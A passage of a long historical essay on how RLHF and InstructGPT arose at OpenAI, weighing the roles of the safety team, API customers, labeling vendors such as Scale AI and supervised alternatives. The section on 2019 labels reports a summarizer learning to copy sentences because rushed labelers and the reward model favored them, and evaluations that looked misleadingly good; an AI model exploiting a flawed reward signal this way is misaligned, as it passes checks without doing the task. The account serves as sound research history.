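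The safety team contributed to the commercial pressure, however, because it wanted a model people could talk to and had helped to build GPT-2, which helped to bring in the money. Bill Gates was the last holdout among the people at Microsoft whose support OpenAI wanted. According to Hao, he wasn't excited by the system that played Dota or by a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. He wanted a model that could read books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions about them. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him their enlarged GPT-2, a pitch Amodei had helped with, and Gates changed his mind just enough for the deal to go through. The demonstration was only part of the reason for the deal, because Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer already supported the investment.

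Brockman testified that Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told the researchers that kids on the internet could do better, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). Brockman was testifying against Musk, so he had a reason to make him look foolish. Still, an investor in 2017 could plausibly have seen a language model that could barely hold a conversation and decided to put the money into something else.

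Heath's highlights from the court evidence are mostly about money and control of the company. We still have to rely mainly on Hao's interviews and the participants' later statements to explain why OpenAI made GPT-2 and GPT-3 as large as it did.

### Did the safety team speed up scaling?

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that Amodei's circle had in effect been "moderate accelerationists". In Ellen's account, they scaled GPT faster than their colleagues wanted and pointed competitors in the same direction by publishing the scaling laws. GPT-2 helped secure Microsoft's money, without which OpenAI might not have been able to afford GPT-3. Ellen argued that progress would have been slower if the safety researchers had refused, because nobody else was ready to train language models on this scale. Ellen guessed that OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by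 at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

Ellen is openly making a case and says the essay isn't a balanced analysis. The essay is most convincing about the lack of competitors, where it relies on Hao's reporting. After GPT-3, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, wanted to pool the company's computing power to train one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Meta asked for more resources and mostly didn't get them. Chinese companies started projects but treated them as one kind of research among many.

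DeepMind, OpenAI's main rival, put more resources into language models after GPT-3. Irving, who had led OpenAI's RLHF team, had moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo in favor of scaling language models that he had brought from OpenAI.

But this evidence supports a claim about OpenAI better than one about its safety team. Hao attributes OpenAI's unusual willingness to spend to its billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Altman and Sutskever would have been there without Amodei. In an online discussion of GPT-3, one commenter said Google's two AI labs didn't believe in scaling the way "Sutskever, Amodei and others" at OpenAI did. Ellen acknowledges that Sutskever played a role and that Radford was Amodei's co-lead. We don't know how much Amodei sped up scaling at OpenAI, and "a few years" seems too high for his circle alone.

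Ellen also thinks that any company that got there first would probably have fine-tuned its models in much the same way, because customers and governments would have demanded it. Christiano agrees, but they disagree about how much difference the help with scaling made. Christiano's guess of a few days covers only his own work, and someone else made the request for ten thousand chips.

Christiano also expects that if companies had spent less on scaling early on, they would have scaled up faster later. This is plausible for AI as a whole, and faster scaling would have helped OpenAI catch up if GPT-3 had been late. But a company has to notice that it is behind before it can catch up, and most companies didn't notice until GPT-3 or ChatGPT came out.

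### A later GPT-3

If GPT-3 had been delayed, the people who might have replaced the safety team would have started working on language models later. John Schulman, for example, turned to language models because of GPT-3. The API opened with GPT-3, so customer complaints would also have come later.

Without its safety team, OpenAI might have needed an extra six months to a year to build a comparable model. This guess assumes that Radford and Sutskever would have continued the work and that Microsoft would still have supplied the computer. A new team would then have needed perhaps another year to learn how to do RLHF. Adding both delays to InstructGPT's actual date, January 2022, puts a replacement between the middle of 2023 and January 2024. The delays might have overlapped, for example if OpenAI had released a smaller model first and customers had complained about it. RLHF would still very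 likely have arrived. Christiano, who talked to people at OpenAI before he started on it, says it was never remotely plausible that nobody would think of using reinforcement learning on language models.

These estimates assume an OpenAI without a safety team. If the same people had worked there but hadn't worried about advanced AI, GPT-3 might have been almost on time, because Amodei had believed in scaling since his work on speech recognition. He wouldn't have argued that OpenAI needed to stay ahead of careless competitors, but he could have argued that bigger models work better, and Altman would probably have agreed. RLHF might still have been late, since researchers without those worries would have had less reason to start on it in 2017. Without the team, Schulman would presumably have kept working on other kinds of reinforcement learning until someone else at OpenAI built a model good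 enough to change his mind.

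## What API customers contributed to InstructGPT

OpenAI had no customers for its language models until June 2020, when it began selling access to GPT-3. In January 2021 it let customers try a version that followed instructions, and in January 2022 it made the InstructGPT models the default. If customers led OpenAI to RLHF, they did so between June 2020 and January 2022.

API customers supplied most of the prompts in InstructGPT's training data, and many switched to the new models before they had to. But the safety team proposed the project, and customers rarely sent instructions until that team gave them a model that could follow instructions. OpenAI also didn't use PPO to train the models customers were using at the time.

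### Selling access to GPT-3

When it launched the API, OpenAI (2020) said that commercial products were one way to fund its mission, and that selling access would teach it what goes wrong when people use AI systems in the real world. It gave people access gradually from a waitlist. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, the companies that tried the API before the launch included Quizlet, Replika and Reddit.

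Customers typed text and the model continued it, often not in the way they wanted. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from Jan Leike. If a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might continue with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, then another about the big bang. That continuation makes sense if the user's sentence comes from a list of exercises for teachers.

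Writing prompts full of examples got around this, but it took effort and used up some of the limited text the model could read at once. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) lists the saved effort and space among the practical advantages of InstructGPT. So customers had good reasons, unrelated to the long-term risks of AI, to want a model that took instructions.

When OpenAI launched its API in June 2020, it told customers that they could improve the model on a specific task by training it on examples, or by "learning from human feedback provided by users or labelers". Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder signed the announcement, so the people launching the product knew about training on human feedback and thought customers might want it. This is evidence against the view that only the safety researchers saw a use for it.

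But the plan was for each customer to train a model for its own task. OpenAI could have built a reasonable business by selling Quizlet a model that wrote good quiz questions and Reddit a model for a different task. It wouldn't have needed a single model that follows everybody's instructions, which is what InstructGPT became.

### Who proposed it

Ouyang, who helped build InstructGPT, told Arize that the alignment team had been working on the method for a while, and that some of its members thought of applying it to GPT-3 immediately after the API opened. Ryan Lowe, who also worked on InstructGPT, added that Christiano, then the team's manager, wrote the original proposal for the project.

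Ouyang gave a slightly different account at an event run by Scale AI, a company that had recruited some of the labelers. In *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), he says that when OpenAI was about to launch the API, a member of his team suggested a more user-friendly way to interact with the models. The team tried reinforcement learning, saw early "signs of life" and decided to put a lot more energy into it. The two accounts differ on whether the idea came just before or just after the launch, but in both it came from the research team.

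OpenAI made the same point in March 2022, writing that the InstructGPT models "were not originally motivated by commercial considerations" and that the aim was progress on long-term alignment problems. The company had some interest in saying this, because it was arguing that safety research also turns out to be good for business, which is more convincing if nobody planned it that way. Leike was also a co-author. Still, the statement fits what Ouyang and Lowe said separately and the team's history, because Christiano had wanted to apply RLHF to language models since 2017.

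The InstructGPT paper's author list supports the same conclusion. Ouyang and colleagues describe the work as a joint project of the Alignment team and mark nine of the 20 authors as primary. The other 11 include Welinder, who helped launch the API, and Fraser Kelton, who ran product at OpenAI according to The Slow Hunch's *Fraser Kelton (GP at Spark Capital, former Head of Product at OpenAI)*. Kelton had seen language models from the customer's side. He had built a platform called Koko, sold it to Airbnb and experimented there with GPT-2 for moderating content, and VentureBeat lists Koko among the companies that tried the API early. So product staff were involved and probably knew better than the researchers what customers wanted, but as far as one can tell, the researchers went to them rather than the reverse.

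None of these accounts comes from the product side, and somebody there may remember asking for a better interface in the spring of 2020. The researchers made their proposal so early that product staff had hardly had time to hear complaints, let alone act on them. So we know the researchers acted first, but not how long product staff would have taken to act without them.

The timing shows that the safety team was nearly ready when the API opened. It was finishing its summarization paper then, and seven months later, in January 2021, OpenAI's customers had an instruction-following model. Christiano left around that time, and the work continued under Leike and Lowe.

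The API also let the researchers test alignment methods on systems with paying users. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that alignment research had historically been rather abstract, and they counted this test among the lessons of the project. They thought that learning what works on current models was essential to improving the methods. A safety team with no customers could have kept working on summaries for another year or two, so the API probably affected what Christiano's group did next, even though the group's method didn't come from it.

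### Where the prompts came from

To train a model to follow instructions, OpenAI needed a large collection of them. The API was the obvious source, but customers rarely sent instructions to the plain GPT-3 models because they had learned that writing text for GPT-3 to continue was what worked.

Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked their labelers to write the first prompts. Some were for any task the labeler could think of, as long as the tasks varied. Others consisted of an instruction with several matching questions and answers. Labelers based the rest on the uses that people had described in their applications to join the API waitlist. So customers influenced the training data even before they used the model.

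The team trained an early InstructGPT model on those prompts and on answers that labelers also wrote, using imitation alone. In January 2021, OpenAI deployed it on the Playground, a web page where customers type directly to a model. Customers began sending instructions because they now had a model that responded to them. A recurring notice told them that OpenAI might use what they typed for training. For the next round of training, the researchers kept at most 200 prompts from any one user and removed personal information. They excluded prompts sent to the API by customers' own products, so the data consists of what people typed when trying the model out, which may differ from what their businesses needed.

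This produced three sets of prompts, one for each training step.

| Step | Prompts | Written by labelers | Sent by customers | What labelers did with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | 11,300 | 1,400 | Wrote a good answer to each |
| Reward model | About 33,000 | 6,600 | 26,600 | Ranked several answers to each |
| PPO | About 31,000 | None | 31,000 | Nothing |

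Customers supplied about three-quarters of the prompts overall, but labelers wrote almost nine in ten of those for supervised fine-tuning, the step that trains GPT-3 to recognize instructions. Customers mattered much more in later steps. PPO used only their prompts, and it could use so many because nobody had to answer or judge them by hand.

The customers' prompts were valuable because they showed that people wanted different things from a language model than researchers had been testing. About 57% of the prompts in the reward model's dataset asked the model to write something or to brainstorm. Only about 18% asked it to classify text or answer questions, the tasks that academic datasets concentrate on because computers can grade them. Ouyang and colleagues think this is one reason labelers preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 trained on two large academic collections, FLAN and T0.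 Ouyang also suspects, though he says this is a guess, that the variety of customers' uses explains why InstructGPT could follow some instructions in French and answer questions about code, which were very rare in its training data. Only 8.4% of the prompts were chat, so in 2021 they gave OpenAI little sign that its most popular product would be a chatbot.

These customers were an unrepresentative sample of the public, since for most of the project OpenAI picked them from a waitlist whose first names came from its own employees. They also didn't decide which answers were good. Labelers did, following the researchers' instructions and usually without knowing what a prompt was for. InstructGPT sometimes listed several possibilities when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, instead of answering directly. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told labelers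 to reward humility about what the model knows.

The API's launch announcement had mentioned feedback from both users and labelers. A product team might have tried user feedback first, since it is cheaper. eBay had tried it with its star ratings and found them useless. OpenAI's researchers already had labelers, and after the copied summaries of 2019 they knew how to check the labelers' work.

Once someone had thought of this procedure, carrying it out did not require a safety researcher. Product staff could also read the waitlist applications, and OpenAI could just as easily have paid labelers to write prompts and answers for a product team. The January 2021 model was the step a product team was most likely to find without help, because it needed only written answers and an ordinary kind of fine-tuning that the API already offered customers.

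### Training and results

The researchers trained GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for all three. A reward model of that size took much less computing than one with 175 billion parameters, which was also sometimes unstable to train. Before starting PPO, the team shifted the reward model's scores so that answers written by the labelers scored zero on average. A positive score therefore meant that the reward model rated an answer above a typical human one.

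Ouyang and colleagues resolved one conflict in the customers' favor by telling the labelers who judged training data to put helping the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. When testing the finished models, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what they really cared about. They explained that training a model to refuse would have meant difficult design decisions, which they left for later. But a product team would probably also have put helpfulness first in training.

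In the main test, labelers compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data the team hadn't used in training. They preferred the 175 billion parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. They also preferred the 1.3 billion parameter InstructGPT to the 175 billion parameter GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger.

Plain GPT-3 was never meant to take bare instructions, so comparing it with InstructGPT is a little unfair. To address this, the team put text in front of each prompt to get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Lowe and his co-author Diogo Almeida held a contest to find the best text, with an hour each to experiment. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to this version of GPT-3 71% of the time. The team also tested the models on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results didn't change much. The gain is real, though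 someone who knew how to write for GPT-3 would have noticed a smaller one.

InstructGPT also invented facts less often. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarizing a text, it did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Most businesses would care about this at least as much as about style. The results on other harms were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no less without that request, and its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for toxic text. It was also no less biased, so its main improvement was in following instructions, which is what customers were paying for.

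Fine-tuning took far less compute than training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues measure compute in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that does a million billion operations a second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, while supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 and PPO took 60. The two fine-tuning stages together come to 1.8% of GPT-3's total, in line with the figure of less than 2% in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). These figures leave out the labelers' pay and failed experiments, but the researchers say that even with data collection and experimental runs, the project cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did.

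In the same announcement, OpenAI suggested that a small amount of training had a large effect because GPT-3 could already do many of these things. They were hard to elicit through careful prompting alone, and fine-tuning made them easy to elicit. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was at that point more cost-effective than training larger models.

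Probably the strongest argument that commercial pressure would have been enough is that a method this cheap, with gains this large, would attract any company that sells a language model. But people knew the cost and the gains only after the project was over. In June 2020 the available evidence came from writing cheerful stories and summarizing Reddit posts. A product manager choosing between projects that summer would have seen a method that had taken the safety team three years, needed thousands of hours of labeling and had never worked on a broad range of tasks.

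### What customers actually used

There is good evidence that customers wanted models that follow instructions. Leike told VentureBeat that customers with access to InstructGPT preferred it to GPT-3, and that it handled about half of the API's traffic before it became the default. Those customers could have stayed with GPT-3. The API already had tens of thousands of developers when OpenAI (2021) ended its waitlist that November, and the company listed the instruction-following models first among the past year's improvements.

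Half the traffic is a lot for a product in beta, but less than one would expect from OpenAI's March 2022 statement that developers "overwhelmingly prefer" the InstructGPT models. These models were the default by then, so some developers were using them without having chosen to. The other half of the earlier traffic may have come from businesses that had already built products around GPT-3 prompts and saw no reason to start over.

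Ilya Sutskever told VentureBeat that the safer and more aligned models were doing much better from a simple market perspective. He and Leike were promoting a launch, but the traffic figure is specific, and OpenAI would hardly have switched every customer to the new models if it didn't believe the figure.

These customers wanted a model that followed instructions, but OpenAI could sell one without the full RLHF recipe. The January 2021 version that first excited customers had learned only by imitating written answers, without a reward model or PPO. OpenAI may have updated it during the year, so we can't be sure what every customer was using when Leike counted the traffic.

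The model that became the default in January 2022 also differed from the one in the paper. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI said the API models were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different" method. It later explained that the new default, text-davinci-001, had learned by imitating answers written by people and answers from its own models that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-002, was trained the same way. The first GPT model on OpenAI's list to use PPO was text-davinci-003, released in late November 2022, days before ChatGPT.

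So customers couldn't use the model behind the 85% figure when it became famous. In January 2022 they got RLHF only in the broad sense of the term. OpenAI called the release the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product, which is fair in that broad sense, because the Alignment team's labelers produced the data and the idea of having people judge the outputs came from the team's earlier work. But the technique that Christiano, Irving and their colleagues had spent years developing, with a reward model and reinforcement learning, didn't reach the API's language customers until almost two and a half years after the API opened.

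This suggests that customers mattered less to RLHF itself than to the work around it. They gave OpenAI a reason to keep paying for labelers and a supply of realistic prompts, and their use of the beta made switching the default model an easy decision. Yet a model trained by imitation seems to have satisfied them for most of 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI shipped one while its Alignment team was writing a paper about PPO. If product staff had been in charge from the beginning, they could easily have stopped at imitation.

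OpenAI did eventually move to PPO, for text-davinci-003 and then for ChatGPT, and by then it was selling to a large market. Some of the push may have come from Schulman's team, which had its own interest in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's customers may have had some use for the technique, but for two years they didn't need it badly enough for anyone to hurry.

A product team without the safety researchers could probably have released an instruction-following model by the end of 2021, within a year of the actual beta, by collecting written answers. They would have known from the waitlist applications what to ask labelers for, and complaints about GPT-3 would have given them a reason to do it. How long they would have taken to add a reward model and PPO is much harder to guess, because they would first have had to notice that written answers weren't enough, and customers don't seem to have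 been telling them so.

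## Whether ready-made labeling services were enough

The argument that somebody would have replaced the safety researchers depends on OpenAI being able to hire people to judge its models' answers. By 2019 it could send text to an outside company, Scale AI, and get thousands of judgments back in an hour. But those judgments often differed from the researchers' own, and the judgments improved only after the Reflection team took over most of the training and checking of labelers. A product team could have learned to do the same, probably within months.

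### What OpenAI could buy

In 2017 labeling was a small job. Each experiment took contractors between 30 minutes and five hours in total, and most people can tell which of two simulated robots is walking better. But Christiano and colleagues thought labeling problems might explain why training on people's answers sometimes worked less well than training on answers from a program. Contractors made mistakes, judged the same game inconsistently and worked at uneven speeds, so many of their answers could cover one short stretch of training. One simulated robot learned unevenly because a contractor strayed from the usual schedule. The researchers suggested that a better system for outsourcing the work might help.

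Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service* (2024) describes Scale as a startup once known for labeling data for self-driving cars and the military. For that work, a labeler might draw a box around each pedestrian in a photograph. Two careful people will draw nearly the same boxes, so a company can catch mistakes by having workers check each other. Catching mistakes this way is much harder when labelers are choosing the best of four summaries.

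Scale AI (2019) wrote that it already labeled millions of pieces of text and images a day, but that OpenAI's subjective tasks and tight deadlines "posed a new challenge for us". OpenAI wanted answers in under 30 minutes, at about 5,000 an hour, according to a summary of Scale's case study titled *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week with low-latency, high-quality human preference labeling*. At that rate, the 60,000 labels for one of the 2019 summarization tasks would have taken twelve hours, so quantity was not a problem.

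Ziegler and colleagues describe how Scale tried to keep the quality of its labels high. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labelers, and questions on which several of them agreed became benchmarks. It mixed these in with the ordinary questions it gave to freelancers, and dropped the freelancers who did badly on them. Customers saw none of this. OpenAI's program sent a text and four possible outputs, and Scale returned a number from 0 to 3.

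Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, told the podcast No Priors that the models of that time "did not seem like anything to us". Scale took the work because it thought OpenAI's people were smart. Wang had a business reason to advertise how early Scale got involved, but none to admit that it saw so little in the project. Scale seems unlikely to have suggested RLHF to anyone.

### What the first labels taught the model

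To check the labels afterwards, two of the researchers each answered 100 questions that Scale's workers had also answered. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed much less often with Scale's labelers, at 38% for cheerful continuations and 46% for Reddit summaries according to the paper's main text. A table in the appendix instead lists those figures as the rates at which labelers agreed with one another, and gives the rates between researchers and labelers as 44% and 38%, respectively. The appendix is probably right, since it lists each kind of agreement separately. In either version, the researchers' agreement with the labelers was at best a little over halfway between random guessing and their agreement with each other.

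These labels taught the model to copy sentences from the text. The original model already did this sometimes. Copied sentences are usually true, so labelers tended to pick them, the reward model learned to score them highly, and PPO made the model copy more. Because OpenAI was collecting labels during training, the next samples labelers saw contained even more copied sentences, and a labeler in a hurry could keep picking them.

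Scale's benchmarks were badly suited to catching freelancers who favored copied sentences. They came from the original model's outputs, so they looked less like the real questions as training went on. They also measured whether a freelancer agreed with Scale's trusted labelers. If the trusted labelers had the same preference, a freelancer who always chose copied sentences would have passed.

OpenAI caused some of this itself. The team believed at first that labels had to arrive during training, so it demanded fast answers even for experiments that didn't need them. Scale changed its usual quality checks to meet that demand. A product manager ordering labels for the first time would more likely have asked for one big batch and given Scale a few weeks.

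The same manager might have been slower to notice that anything was wrong. Scale's workers also judged the finished models, a practice Ziegler and colleagues called "perilous" because a model trained to please certain people will probably please them again in the test. In that test the summarizer looked far better than human writers. The researchers knew the scores were misleading partly because they routinely judged outputs themselves. A product team that trusted the scores might have released the summarizer and learned about the copying from customers. Customers would have noticed quickly that a summary was just the opening of the article, but the company would have lost some time and been embarrassed.

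The labelers weren't as wrong as they seemed, either. In 2020, labelers trained by the Reflection team still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human summary. Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 of these comparisons, focusing on the 20 in which labelers had most strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of the 20, the human summary left out a key point, often because its writer assumed the reader had seen the headline. In 10, it included information that wasn't in the article. So part of the trouble with news in 2019 came from the human summaries, and better labelers would not have fixed it.

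### What the Reflection team changed in 2020

In 2019 OpenAI bought finished labels. In 2020 it recruited labelers through the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge and the freelancing site Upwork, then trained and checked them itself on a website it built for the purpose.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers and talked through disagreements with them before writing instructions for everyone else. The 2019 instructions for Reddit posts had four short points. The new ones listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, starting with whether it captured the essence of the post, and included a guide to Reddit slang.

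New labelers went through paid training, where they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. For each comparison after training, labelers wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read it might miss. They then read the post and rated on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were.

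Between 10 and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare labelers and show them where they differed. Researchers answered questions in the shared chat room, held office hours and occasionally discussed disagreements by video call. They paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one reason to rush. They also fired the weakest workers. The team had time for this because it now sent out large batches and retrained its models in between.

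On a subset of the comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because the labelers were choosing between two summaries instead of four and would have agreed half the time by guessing. The table also shows each figure in parentheses on a common scale, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. The 2019 rows use the figures from the appendix.

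| Task | Options | Researchers with each other | Researchers with labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuations, 2019 | 4 | 62% (0.49) | 44% (0.25) |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | 4 | 61% (0.48) | 38% (0.17) |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 2 | 73% (0.46) | 77% (0.54) |

On this rough scale, the researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both years, so the task had probably not become much easier. The labelers agreed with the researchers very little at first, but by 2020 they did so as well as the researchers agreed with each other. The 2020 figures somewhat overstate agreement because they leave out cases where somebody saw no difference between the summaries. For the whole training set, the team estimated that researchers and labelers agreed 73% of the time, or 0.46 on this scale, which is still a large improvement.

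Researchers who discussed a comparison agreed on it about 95% of the time. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from people weighing the same qualities differently, which instructions and conversation can change.

Other parts of the procedure seem to have mattered less. Excluding labels from less reliable workers did not improve the reward model. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually paid for one label per comparison to get more comparisons. This fits John Schulman's view that random mistakes do less harm than consistent biases. A product team could probably have skipped some of the checking, as long as its labelers weren't all making the same mistake.

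### The forty contractors behind InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, OpenAI used freelancers it had hired itself and specialized labelers recruited by Scale, according to Andresen. The labelers, about 40 in all, first had to pass a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive text and rank answers, then compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers graded, and named the groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech. The cutoffs were roughly 75% agreement with the researchers and a grade of 6 out of 7 on the written replies.

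The test doesn't seem to have made the labelers more consistent. Those who passed agreed with each other about 73% of the time. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them, and this group agreed 77% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The test was mostly meant to find people who would notice harmful content, so these results don't show that it failed. But they suggest that by then OpenAI could take people straight from a supplier and get usable judgments. The untested group only judged finished models, though, and presumably worked from instructions that the team had spent a long time improving.

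The instructions changed throughout the project. At first, labelers marked whether an answer was potentially harmful. The researchers dropped that question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the answer, and instead asked about specific things, such as whether the answer contained violent content. Someone new to the work would probably also have made the mistake of asking about potential harm.

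InstructGPT took about 20,000 hours of human feedback, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). That is about three months of full-time work for 40 people. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, it would cost $400,000. A company that could afford to train GPT-3 could easily afford that, so money would not have stopped a product team.

### How quickly a product team could have learned this

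No one needed to worry about advanced AI to design the 2020 procedure. A competent call center manager would have suggested its written instructions, paid training, spot checks and regular feedback. The researchers' willingness to repeatedly do the labelers' job themselves was less ordinary. Their safety work gave them a reason to care whether labelers rewarded the right thing, but customer complaints would have given a product team a simpler one.

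Fixing the labels may have taken about six months. Ziegler and colleagues reported their trouble with labels in September 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues reported the solution in September 2020, but the same team also trained larger models and ran many other experiments in that year. Later, with that experience, the team went from the opening of the API to a first instruction-following model in about seven months, although that model needed only written answers.

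A product team starting from nothing would probably have needed about six months to get good comparisons, or closer to a year if it had begun by trusting a supplier's scores. This time counts toward the year or so that a new team would have needed to learn all of RLHF, and is probably a large part of it.

Meta is the most useful company to compare with OpenAI. If it began collecting preference comparisons for Llama 2 only after ChatGPT came out, it must have set up the labeling in well under eight months. But by then OpenAI had published a long appendix on how to manage labelers, and Meta was buying in a much more developed market. Interconnects reported that by early 2024 Scale was approaching a billion dollars in annualized revenue from data services for techniques like RLHF. In Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson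 says that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of the company's data and that OpenAI was looking for more specialized providers. By then a company could buy labeling and change suppliers when it liked.

In 2019 Scale had to build a new system to handle OpenAI's order, and it went on to use that system in its other language work. Wang also said that Scale kept developing the work with OpenAI's RLHF team from then on. People who say that labeling services made RLHF easy for anyone may be thinking of this later market. The safety researchers can look unnecessary now because of services they helped create. Scale could have learned the same things from another customer, but only if that customer had placed a similarly difficult order.

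A product team in 2020 would also have found written example answers easier to buy than comparisons. A manager can judge an example answer by reading it, but a comparison is a single number that looks the same whether or not the labeler read the text. A team that was unhappy with its comparisons and didn't know why could reasonably have decided to pay for more written answers instead.

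## Whether supervised training could have taken RLHF's place

If OpenAI had paid for written answers instead of comparisons, it would still have had a model that followed instructions, because its first one was trained that way. Christiano thinks that model would have been only slightly worse than one trained with RLHF, while Oliver Habryka thinks the difference explains most of ChatGPT's success. In tests from 2022, the difference fell somewhere in between, and it was probably larger for a public chatbot than for a tool sold to developers.

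### Training on academic exercises

In 2021 two groups taught language models to follow instructions without asking anyone to judge the outputs. Google trained FLAN, and BigScience, an open research collaboration, trained T0. Both groups took datasets that language researchers had already built for tasks such as classifying reviews or answering questions about a passage, put an instruction in front of each example, and trained a model to produce the known answer. A film review labeled "positive", for instance, becomes a question about whether the reviewer liked the film, with "yes" as the right answer. Ouyang and colleagues note that studies of this kind consistently find that the training also helps on tasks the model wasn't trained on.

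This was cheap because the answers already existed, and a product team could have copied it. To test it, the InstructGPT team fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each collection. Labelers then compared each model's answers to customers' prompts with those of a baseline, a GPT-3 of the same size fine-tuned only to imitate answers the labelers wrote.

| Version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | What it learned from | Reinforcement learning | How often labelers preferred it to the baseline |
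|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | About 1 million academic examples | No | 27% |
| FLAN | About 1 million academic examples | No | 30% |
| Baseline | About 13,000 prompts with written answers | No | (50% by definition) |
| InstructGPT | The same, plus rankings for about 33,000 prompts | Yes | 73% |

InstructGPT beat a supervised baseline 73% of the time, while T0 and FLAN beat it 27% and 30% of the time. The baseline therefore beat T0 and FLAN by about as much as InstructGPT beat it, so RLHF doesn't account for all of InstructGPT's lead over them. Without any reinforcement learning, training on thirteen thousand prompts gave better results than training on a million academic examples.

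T0 and FLAN scored low mostly because the test used customers' prompts, which seldom resembled the academic tasks the two models were trained on. Ouyang and colleagues add that collections of such tasks struggle to cover the variety of things real users type. On a test made of classification problems, FLAN might well have won, since PPO by itself made GPT-3 worse at several academic benchmarks. The low scores are therefore little evidence about whether anyone needed a reward model.

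The comparison between InstructGPT and the baseline is much better evidence, because both models learned from the same labelers' answers to the same kind of prompt. Labelers still chose the baseline's answer about a quarter of the time.

This is a fair measure of what RLHF added to OpenAI's existing written answers. It is a less fair measure of what OpenAI would have gained by spending the same money on more written answers, because InstructGPT was also trained on all the rankings. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have put that extra labor into written answers and run the test again. The team did take some care over the supervised models, keeping the version of each from training that its reward model scored highest.

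The exact size of the gap also shouldn't carry much weight. If the Bradley-Terry formula held perfectly, labelers would have preferred InstructGPT to FLAN and T0 about 87% of the time in a direct comparison. They preferred it 78% and 79% of the time, respectively.

### Imitating the best answers

OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with a supervised method it called FeedME, which used human judgments because the models learned to imitate top-rated outputs as well as human-written answers.

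Suppose labelers rate 100 answers and give 15 of them the top score of 7. FeedME trains the model to write like those 15. The model learns nothing from the other 85, even if one of them insulted the user, and it doesn't learn which of the 15 was best. A reward model learns from both good and bad answers. During PPO it scores the model's new answers, so training pushes the model away from insults. A LessWrong commenter comparing the two methods argued that a model trained on every output above some threshold will never do better than a typical output above it. A company can raise the threshold or repeat the process with the improved model, but it has to pay for new ratings each time.

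Another commenter expected the two methods to differ modestly in the quality of their good answers and more in how often they produced bad ones. The commenter called this a pretty uninformed guess, though it fits the mechanism.

For most of 2022, many experienced users believed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* is a correction by a LessWrong user who had talked for months with dozens of people about the model's odd behavior "due to RLHF". This user had also put RLHF in the title of an earlier post about mode collapse, in which a model loses variety and keeps returning to the same few kinds of output. Nobody contradicted this until OpenAI's training method came to light. The mistake doesn't show that supervised training and RLHF gave nearly the same results, because OpenAI hadn't yet released a language model trained with PPO on its API, so outsiders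 had nothing to compare text-davinci-002 with.

Text-davinci-002 may also have benefited indirectly from RLHF. In a thread that the post describes, Jan Leike said the samples that labelers rated came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few, if any, from models that had only learned to predict text. He didn't say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some of them were trained with PPO, then text-davinci-002 learned partly from the output of RLHF models, and without RLHF, OpenAI would have had worse samples to train it on.

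Once text-davinci-003 had added a reward model and PPO, outsiders could compare the two methods. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* is one such comparison. Scale had supplied human feedback for the new model and was advertising its own model-comparison software, so it had two reasons to find an improvement. It found one, but the results are mixed enough to be believable.

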